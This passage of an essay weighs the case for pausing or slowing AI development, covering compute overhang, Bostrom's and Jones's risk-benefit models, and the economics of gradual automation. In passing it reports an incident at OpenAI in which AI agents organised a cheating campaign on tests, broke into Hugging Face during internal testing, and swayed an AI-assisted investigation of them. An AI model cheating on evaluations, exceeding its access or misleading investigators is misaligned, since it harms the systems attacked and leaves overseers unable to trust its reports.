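### Slowing now or saving the time for later

One objection Grace collected is that safety work may be most useful just before people build the dangerous system. If so, developers should get as close to danger as they can and stop there. The objection is stronger because AI may soon do much of the safety research. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, a month of delay in 2028 could achieve more than a month of delay now.

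The investigation at OpenAI was a small trial of this idea. The three investigators judged it completely infeasible to analyze more than 70,000 messages and files manually in the time they had, Mother Jones reported. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, but found it unreliable at this kind of work. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

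So people still have to check the work, and checking limits how much AI can help. If AI does a share s of a project k times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Suppose people must spend a quarter of a project's original effort on checking, and AI does the other three quarters ten times as fast. The project then goes about 3.1 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 4 times as fast. If results become harder to check as models become more capable, people's share of the work grows and the speed-up shrinks.

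This favours slowing down when AI is good enough to help with safety research but people can still catch its mistakes. Amodei's description of current models fits that period fairly well. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think that the models assisting the investigation would try to sabotage it, but he expects that this will probably change, which is a reason not to wait much longer. Another reason not to wait is that AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. If developers saved all of the delay for later, they would have to recognise the right moment and be willing to stop then.

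### How a pause can store up a jump

Delay could create a greater danger through a problem called overhang. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year and do nothing else. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better methods with small experiments. When the ban ends, a developer can use all the new chips and methods at once, so the next model is much more capable than the last. Without the ban, developers would have built several models in between, and people would have had a chance to notice problems in each before the next arrived.

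The size of the jump depends on how fast each input grows. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year, and that the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling to about a third each year. The second trend is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The following example uses growth of 5 times a year for usable compute and 3 to 6 times for efficiency, where the higher figure allows for AI having sped up research since 2024. The two multiply:

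growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Without a pause, effective compute would therefore grow 15- to 30-fold in a year. The table shows how much of that growth would build up unused during a one-year ban on large training runs. In the rows marked "half speed", researchers make half their usual progress that year because they cannot run large experiments.

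| What continues during the year | Compute stored | Efficiency stored | Possible jump | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 5× | 3–6× | 15–30× | None |
| Chip production, research at half speed | 5× | 1.7–2.4× | 9–12× | 2–3 months |
| Research only | None | 3–6× | 3–6× | 6–7 months |
| Research at half speed only | None | 1.7–2.4× | 1.7–2.4× | 9–10 months |

The last column shows how far developers would still be behind the path without a pause after using everything they had stored, not counting the time the new training run takes. For example, if only research continued and efficiency tripled, developers would have 3 times the effective compute instead of 15 times. That is a fifth of what they would have had without a pause, and at growth of 15 times a year, closing the gap would take ln 5 ÷ ln 15 of a year, or about seven months.

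If chip production and research both continue during a twelve-month pause, developers can return to the old path afterwards but cannot get ahead of it. The pause still provides extra time while it lasts. Models due in its second month arrive about ten months late, while those due in the twelfth are hardly late at all. The drawback is that developers skip the intermediate steps when they catch up.

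The full jump of 15 to 30 times is an upper limit. Someone has to pay for five times as many chips during a year in which nobody may train a larger model with them, and companies would probably order fewer if they expected the pause to last. The chips also need buildings and electricity. The limit could be higher if AI now does enough research to raise efficiency more than sixfold a year.

Lifland's group modelled a smaller case, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining. They estimate that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A pause on large training runs alone therefore gains much less time than its length suggests. As the table also suggests, the remedy is to slow research and chip production as well.

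Rules for ending a pause could also reduce the jump. If each new model could use at most three times the effective compute of the last, and developers had to test each one for two months, it would take three or four steps, or six to eight months, to use up the stored capacity. Karnofsky described a similar sequence of small increases with pauses between them, which he thought might plausibly last for decades.

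Another possibility is to cap the size of training runs but let training continue. With compute fixed and efficiency still growing 3 to 6 times a year, progress that would otherwise take one year would take about two to two and a half years. Progress would not jump suddenly while the cap held, but unused chips would accumulate, and lifting the cap all at once would allow a jump by making them available for larger runs.

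### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher then at the open research group EleutherAI, included overhang in a broader argument against a pause, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, and argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely in three ways. It would make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, and it would raise the chance of a sudden leap in which a few AIs gained enormous power. It would also push AI research underground or into countries with weaker rules.

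Her point about alignment research has held up in one respect. In 2023, nobody could have watched hundreds of agents organise a cheating campaign, because the models were not capable of it. Three years of studying GPT-4 would have taught researchers less about this problem than METR learned from a week of records. If the worst problems appear only in more capable models, a pause delays the evidence researchers need.

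But Belrose was objecting to a pause at the level of GPT-4, and the objection weakens as models improve. A pause now would leave researchers with models that show plenty of the behaviour they want to understand, as Amodei says. Belrose's argument supports stopping at a level where researchers can learn from the models. It would support never stopping only if what researchers learned from each new generation outweighed the added danger, and the incident at OpenAI makes that hard to assume.

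She was also more hopeful about alignment than most supporters of a pause. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain, and training adjusts those numbers directly towards the behaviour they want. She concluded that aligning AI should be easier than raising people well. Hubinger's favourable view of current models partly supports this. However, the head of a leading laboratory says that researchers understand very little of what they can see inside a model. Training also pushes a model towards whatever the scoring program rewards, which can be cheating if the training environment is broken.

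Her fear of a sudden leap is sound if a pause stops only large training runs, but much less so if the pause also covers research and chips or ends in stages. Such a pause would be harder to enforce, so research would be more likely to move elsewhere. Lifland accepts part of this. He thinks the slowdown has to last for years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind.

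## Weighing the benefits lost to delay against the risks

A slowdown that lasts for years, as Lifland wants, could mean that people die of diseases AI would have cured sooner. Andreessen calls such deaths a form of murder, but the point is easier to judge by comparing the deaths a delay would cause with the deaths it would prevent by making a catastrophe less likely. That comparison can show how far the risk would have to fall to make the delay worthwhile, but not whether extra time for safety work would lower the risk.

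### The break-even point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. That is a little over 60 million a year out of about 8 billion people, or roughly 0.75 per cent. Let s be the share of those deaths that AI would prevent. A year's delay then costs 60 million × s lives. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, so each percentage point off the chance of it saves 80 million lives on average. The two sides balance when

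fall in extinction risk = 0.75 × s percentage points

To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from, say, 5 per cent to 4.25 per cent if AI would prevent every death, but only to 4.925 per cent if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths.

The longer the delay, the more it must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent every death, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points. Someone who expects this and puts the risk at 5 per cent, the low end of the survey that Buterin cites, should therefore reject the delay on this count, even if it removed the risk completely. Someone who expects AI to prevent a tenth of deaths should accept the same delay if it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 points.

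A year's delay would lead to the same number of extra deaths even if AI's benefits arrived gradually, as they would, since new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. Suppose AI would prevent 10 per cent of deaths in its first year, 20 per cent in its second and so on, up to 50 per cent from the fifth year onwards. A year's delay would then lead to extra deaths equal to 10 per cent of a year's deaths in each of five years, or 50 per cent in total. So s is the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent. There would be fewer extra deaths if other medical research would find the same cures in the meantime, or if trials would take until the same date anyway.

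The same calculation applies to short delays. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining holds up dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If it holds up medical benefits by the same amount, and AI would prevent every death, the delay would lead to 340,000 to 510,000 deaths. It would offset those deaths if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000.

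### Years of life instead of lives

Counting lives gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. Most of the people AI would save in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. Counting years of life corrects for this:

fall in extinction risk = 0.75 × s × (years gained per person saved ÷ years lost per person killed) percentage points

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If each person AI saves gained another 10 years (an invented figure), the break-even point would fall to a quarter of its earlier value.

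| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Needed fall in risk, counting lives | Needed fall in risk, counting years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 points | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.09 points |
| 10% | 0.075 points | 0.019 points |
| 1% | 0.0075 points | 0.0019 points |

The correction disappears if AI stops ageing. A 90-year-old alive at that point might then gain as many centuries as a child, but people who die in an AI catastrophe would lose those centuries too. Each person saved gains about as many years as each person killed loses, so the break-even point returns to roughly 0.75 × s points, however long people would live. The prospect of very long lives therefore has much less effect on whether to wait a year than on whether to build the technology at all.

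### Counting people who do not exist yet

The calculation so far includes only people alive today. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, also counted everyone who might ever live. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars and that about ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He estimated the loss at about 10²⁹ potential lives a second if computers could run human minds.

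Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one chance in a billion. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, which is roughly Bostrom's own figure.

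He was not arguing for a permanent ban on advanced technology. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. If settling the galaxies requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe. Waiting also leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that could end civilisation before AI arrives.

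*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those background dangers against the danger of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In an example with invented numbers, the AI risk starts at 20 per cent, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the background dangers have a 0.1 per cent annual chance of ending civilisation. The best time to launch is then in about 29 years, when the AI risk has fallen to just under 1 per cent. So even someone who gives full weight to future generations eventually has a reason to stop waiting.

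Many people find it hard to accept the sacrifice this view would require of people alive today. A one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk saves, on average, eight of them. Bostrom's argument implies that the same reduction would justify 60 million deaths now, because trillions of people might live later. People who hold a person-affecting view reject that exchange. They think what matters is how lives go for the people who have them, and that nobody is worse off for never having existed.

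The person-affecting view also has a problem, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes which people are born. Suppose a reckless launch leaves the world barely habitable in 2150. The people living then could not say the launch had made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. A strict version of the view therefore gives almost no reason to care about the distant future, and few people accept that either.

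Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view, when judging how fast technology should advance, must balance the danger of extinction against the danger that people now alive will die of old age before they can benefit. His 2026 paper works out that balance in detail.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch that kills everyone with probability x increases life expectancy when

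(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that people would live another 1,400 years. If they would live another 60 years instead, the limit falls to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if each of those years is also twice as good. Hardly anyone faces a choice between launching now and never launching, so no one should accept a 97 per cent risk when waiting could make the launch safer.

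Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time. If it starts at p₀ and safety work removes a fraction g of what remains each year, the best time to launch, in years from now, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waits, assuming safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

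| What the model takes into account | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life with superintelligence is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in an already long life | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

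The best wait is longer when safety work proceeds at a moderate pace than when it is very slow or very fast. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and only length of life counts, it is best to launch at once when safety work removes 1 per cent of the risk a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. At 10 per cent a year the best wait is 9.4 years, and at 90 per cent it is only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done.

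One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate, so 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. That is 200 million a year, more than three times the number he gives elsewhere in the paper. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a short wait. In the simplest case, with a 20 per cent risk, putting the present death rate of 0.75 per cent in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. If the rate reaches 1 per cent as the same people grow older, the best wait is about eight and a half years. The correction matters less if life with superintelligence is twice as good and people value later years less, because waiting then also postpones a better life. The best wait then rises from nothing to about two and a half years. For a risk of 5 per cent, it is still best to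 launch at once.

Bostrom's main conclusion is that, in many of his scenarios, it is best to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like others who would save a delay for the end, he expects safety work to achieve most once researchers have the real system. He assumes that the risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the next year, and more slowly after that.

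This advice also depends on the death rate. In one scenario superintelligence is five years away, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. The best pause after that is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is then about 20 per cent. In Bostrom's model, it would be better to skip the five years if people could, and pause for the same 1.3 years, although the risk at launch would be about 26 per cent. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, which are the same either way, 74 per cent of people now alive would survive the hurried launch. At his death rate of 2.5 per cent, only about 70 per cent would survive the later one, so hurrying saves lives. At 0.75 per cent, about 77 per cent would survive the later launch, so more people die if it is hurried, though someone could still prefer to hurry for the sake of a better life.

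The pause rests on the assumption that a finished system is harmless until its developer releases it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal tests, so a more capable system might do serious damage during the months set aside for making it safe. Bostrom notes that AI close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous through weapons or war, which is a reason to keep the pause short. But if ordinary medicine cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, far fewer people would die during the wait. The best pause would then rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in a scenario where superintelligence is already available and carries a 50 per cent risk.

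### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a developer who launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree first. Bostrom could reply that people who die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either. But most people distinguish between failing to rescue someone and exposing them to a new danger, and a total of life-years leaves out that difference.

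The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed. He notes that x could stand for the fraction of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. The calculation therefore treats a 20 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a fifth of humanity, though many people who might accept that risk would refuse to choose who dies.

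Haggstrom expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom has little evidence against it. Bostrom's adjustment for the falling value of extra years uses a typical figure from health economics, which has only studied lives of ordinary length.

Haggstrom was also angry that Bostrom published the half of the analysis that favours speed and left future generations for later work. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for acceleration and ignore its assumptions. Bostrom did warn, in a note above the online version, that finding the best date overall requires considering other important factors, and the paper recommends no policy. The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire,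 and supporters of an early pause should take one of them seriously. If people pause too soon and the pause seems to achieve nothing, they may refuse to pause again when it would help.

### Jones on wealth and survival

AI could also make people richer, and they might accept some danger in return. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of ending the world. Society chooses how many years to use AI and then stops, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached.

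The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption, a ratio that Jones writes as v(c). He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. One more year of AI adds g to consumption and puts at risk a life worth v times consumption. It is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no greater than g. As people grow richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and being alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop when

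v(c) = g ÷ δ

With growth of 10 per cent a year and v at 6, AI is worth using at all only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 per cent. Jones compared risks of 1 and 2 per cent, which fall on either side of that threshold, and said he had made both numbers up.

How soon people should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, utility (economists' measure of how well off someone is) is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is 2 or more, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

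| γ | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction at 1% a year | Best choice at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | Never start |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | Never start |

The first two rows differ because v rises faster with consumption when γ is 2 than when it is 1. At 1 per cent a year, people should stop when v reaches 10. With γ at 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. The logarithm must therefore reach 4, which means consumption of e⁴, or about 55, times today's level. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher than today.

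Because utility has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth would improve a person's life only modestly. In Jones's calculations with γ at 2, the utility of an average American's life today is 6 and the maximum is 7. A person offered infinite consumption in a single gamble should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death. With γ at 3, the limit is about one in thirteen.

The value of longer life has no such ceiling in these models. By the same formula that gave Bostrom 97 per cent, people who care only about length of life should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if AI would double life expectancy. In Jones's fuller model, large risks can also be acceptable if AI reduces mortality, even when γ is high. Wealth alone cannot justify a large risk unless the value of additional wealth falls slowly as people get richer, so the case for a dangerous launch depends mostly on medical benefits.

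A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* complained that the model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues risky choices. Jones does count future people, but in his simplest model this doesn't change the answer. They would lose their lives if humanity went extinct and the extra growth forever if AI were stopped, and their number multiplies both losses equally. A pause would only postpone the growth, so future people would lose far less and the model would support much more caution.

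In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) added pauses, safety progress and growth from sources other than AI to the model. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected the results on pauses, and that the corrected code showed that a pause is best in some cases. All these models assume that society can make one decision about AI, which *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma model* calls "a big if".

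### Which numbers anyone can measure

The calculations disagree mainly because their authors choose different inputs, and the most influential ones are hard to measure.

| Input | Effect on the answer | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | Sets the cost of waiting | Yes, from population records |
| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cost of waiting rises in proportion | Only after AI has done it |
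| Value of a year of life in money | Sets the risk at which AI is not worth using | Roughly, from what people accept for small risks |
| How fast wealth loses its value | Moves Jones's acceptable total risk from 33% to 4% | Roughly, within ordinary ranges of wealth |
| Risk of extinction now | Decides whether waiting is worth considering | No, experts can only estimate it |
| Fall in risk per year of delay | Sets the benefit of waiting | Partly, from tests and incidents |
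| Weight given to future people | Moves the break-even point from 0.75 points to a ten-millionth of a point | No, it is a moral judgement |

Two people can agree on every measurable number and still disagree about whether to delay AI by a year. If one counts only people alive today and the other counts all future generations, a medical breakthrough is unlikely to settle their disagreement. They are more likely to agree if both count only the living, because they then differ mostly on how much AI will improve medicine and what a year of safety work achieves. Trials of AI-designed drugs will give some evidence on medicine. On safety, researchers can check whether later models still escape sandboxes or cheat on tests after developers try to fix the problem, but they would still have to guess how such behaviour relates to extinction.

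Bostrom also modelled what to do when the risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. In this version, researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so even a dangerous one sometimes passes. If superintelligence is five years away, acting on the test results lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. If it is available at once, the tests shorten the average pause by two years but raise the risk by 1.5 percentage points. These gains depend on honest results and on developers who will act on them, and OpenAI's ExploitGym tests lacked both.

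## Whether faster change brings larger benefits

AI can lose part of its benefit if it brings change too quickly, because people need time to change jobs and governments need time to learn what can go wrong. Bostrom and Jones do not include this loss in their calculations, where a benefit is the same size however quickly it arrives.

### Having a technology and having it sooner

Getting a technology sooner adds only what people would enjoy from it in the meantime, which can be much less than the value of having it at all. Suppose AI eventually raises everyone's income by 20 per cent for good, and people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before. Having AI is then worth almost seven years of present income, but having it a year sooner is worth only about a fifth of one year's income. The long rise in life expectancy that Buterin points to is evidence about the value of having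 technology at all, whereas a decision to delay AI by a year concerns the value of having it sooner.

Both must be weighed against the cost of adjustment, which is what people lose while they retrain, move house or look for work. This cost depends on how fast the change comes. In an example with invented figures, an occupation employs 100,000 people, who each earn $50,000 a year and produce $50,000 worth of work. AI can do each job for $20,000 a year, so a company saves $30,000 a year on every job it automates. The economy as a whole gains that money only if the worker produces something elsewhere. At most 8,000 of these workers a year can find new jobs as good as their old ones.

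| Over the first 15 years | Automation takes 3 years | Automation takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated each year | 33,333 | 6,667 |
| Most workers without a job at one time | 76,000 | None |
| Company savings | $40.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Wages lost by people without work | $23.75 billion | None |
| Net gain | $16.75 billion | $22.5 billion |

After the fifteenth year, AI adds $3 billion a year in both cases. The fast version is worth less because the economy pays for the AI during the first five years while most of the people it replaced produce nothing. Companies would still choose the fast version, since it saves them $18 billion more and they do not have to cover the lost wages. The table also leaves out the debt, illness and family trouble that come with long unemployment.

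The result depends on how easily people change jobs. If 40,000 workers a year could do so, none would have to wait for a new job, and fast automation would be worth $18 billion more than slow. The evidence suggests that people move slowly. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that only 2.7 per cent of American workers in routine jobs moved each year to work that automation had not disrupted. At that rate, even automation spread over fifteen years would be too fast in the example. The paper also cites research on people who held routine jobs in 1985, whose wages had fallen 16 per cent by 2007 relative to those of similar workers in other occupations.

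### Learning before it is too late to turn back

A society might also want to go slowly because it does not yet know whether a technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out when this is a good reason to wait. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as mass disinformation or AI-aided attacks on computer systems. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools might find, for instance, that chatbots harm learning but can no longer be removed.

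A sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − g₀) + (D − N) ÷ (ρ − g₁)]

The left side is this year's gain, output with the new technology (N) minus output with the old (O). On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The terms in brackets are the loss to a stuck sector, which permanently gives up the old technology's output and suffers yearly damage D. This damage exceeds the new technology's output. The old technology improves at rate g₀ and the new one at g₁, and people discount the future at rate ρ.

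Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls and more sectors should switch. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using AI would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. Their formula then gives these shares of the economy that should have adopted the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Adoption if AI improves 2.6% a year | Adoption if AI improves 3.8% a year |
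|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

The better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades, partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with capability, as it would if better AI produced more convincing disinformation. A short wait also matters less when most of the benefit lies far ahead. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the future output of a technology growing at 2.6 per cent is worth about 71 times this year's output, compared with 500 times for one growing at 3.8 per cent. A year's delay would lose only a small part of the larger total, while a disaster could destroy all of it. The gap between the totals is so large partly because 3.8 per cent is very close to the discount rate.

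Companies left to themselves would adopt a new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A social media company might even profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each sector according to the harm it might do to others. Where officials cannot set such taxes, they could bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls.

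### Where the case for gradual adoption fails

If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η and the right-hand side of the formula would both be zero, and each sector should adopt AI as soon as it is more productive than the old technology. If the damage is smaller than what AI produces, gradual adoption is still best in the model, but faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt more quickly.

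The model's most disputable assumption is that society learns about the danger simply by waiting, so that a disaster comes to light at the same rate whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, found that learning about harms from real use generally favours faster adoption, because regulators discover problems sooner. Accelerationists make the same point when they say that people should use a technology first and fix the problems afterwards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose an intermediate approach in which a regulator would either allow immediate release or require a trial in a restricted setting. After a trial, it would approve or withdraw the system.

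People probably learn in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. The company learns both by scaling and by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. It favors the technology more than society does because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's safest policy is to cap how much the company may scale up in each period, and to raise the cap or leave it unchanged as evidence comes in. The regulator does not need to know what the company knows. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, society benefits too.

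The cap also partly answers the worry that temporary controls become permanent. At every stage, the regulator finds no other rule that would do at least as well in all cases and better in some, so it has no reason to go back on the policy. But the proof covers only a single company, and a company with a rival close behind might go right up to the cap for fear of losing, whatever it had learned. The regulator also has to calculate the best path from its own information, and Hayek's followers would doubt that it can.

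This work is mainly about using AI, and its conclusions don't fully apply to building it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology improves at a fixed rate whether or not anyone adopts it. They therefore show when a hospital or a bank should hold back from using AI, but not whether a laboratory should train its next model. AI can also cause harm before anyone adopts it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test.

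### Workers who cannot borrow

The worked example treated a dollar of lost wages as equal to a dollar of company savings. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) explain why a dollar can be worth more to a displaced worker, and why companies ignore this.

Someone who loses a job to a machine usually earns little until they retrain or find other work. Borrowing during the bad years and repaying later would make sense, but banks seldom lend to people without a job. If automation reduces a worker's income by $10,000 this year and adds $11,000 to incomes next year, a company facing an interest rate of 5 per cent counts that as a good investment. A worker who is behind on the rent might refuse the trade even if she received the whole $11,000. The interest rate reflects the patience of people who have savings, so companies that use it to judge investments automate too much and too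 early.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the American economy, using the wages of different occupations since 1980. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, compared with 22 years at the best speed. To slow automation to that speed, a government would tax it at about 5 per cent, raise the tax to 7 per cent over a decade and let it fall to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations would gain as much as if their consumption rose by 0.80 per cent. Other workers would lose 0.19 per cent and later generations 0.08 per cent, which leaves a gain of 0.20 per cent for society.

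That gain is modest and sensitive to how the economists build the model. An earlier version of the same work, Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2022), put it at 4 per cent, twenty times as much, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size.

The case for slowing down disappears if displaced workers have savings, can borrow freely, find new work at once, or get enough government support during the bad years. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that the government would provide enough. Using wage supplements to give workers displaced by automation the same benefit as a slowdown would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. The existing American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade would cost $27.6 billion on the same basis.

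The efficiency argument for slowing automation fits AI less well than it fits factory robots. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI for language tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. If AI left people with no other job to move to, their income would never recover, so they would have no future earnings to borrow against. Their loss would be worse, but this efficiency argument would no longer apply, and a government that slowed automation would be doing so out of fairness.

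Lehr and Restrepo also find that a temporary tax on automation would have helped, at 7.5 to 10 per cent between 1985 and 1995 and close to nothing by 2020. But they estimate no gain from slower technological progress over the same period, even if the government had taxed nothing. A small tax deters companies only from uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, while slower progress takes away the most valuable uses as well. In their model, faster progress is always beneficial once the right tax is in place. The model doesn't include disasters, so it can't address Amodei's worries about dangerous agents. But if lost jobs are the only concern, taxing automation is a better remedy than delaying the next frontier model.

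### Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is the usual example of technology making a country rich long before it did much for its workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

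Allen argues that new machines raised the demand for capital, so its owners earned more. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. They saved and invested much of this income, and once the stock of machines and buildings had caught up with the new technology, wages grew along with output. If he is right, the high profits helped bring about the later rise in wages, and a government that had held profits down might have prolonged the pause in wage growth.

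In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of this. He calculates that Allen's method should give a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, and newer data give almost the same figure. The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein. Allen's version of that index, which uses his own estimate of the cost of living, gives 18 per cent. Two other estimates, which Crafts sees no good reason to prefer, put the rise at 35 and 46.5 per cent, and the higher of these exceeds the rise in output per worker.

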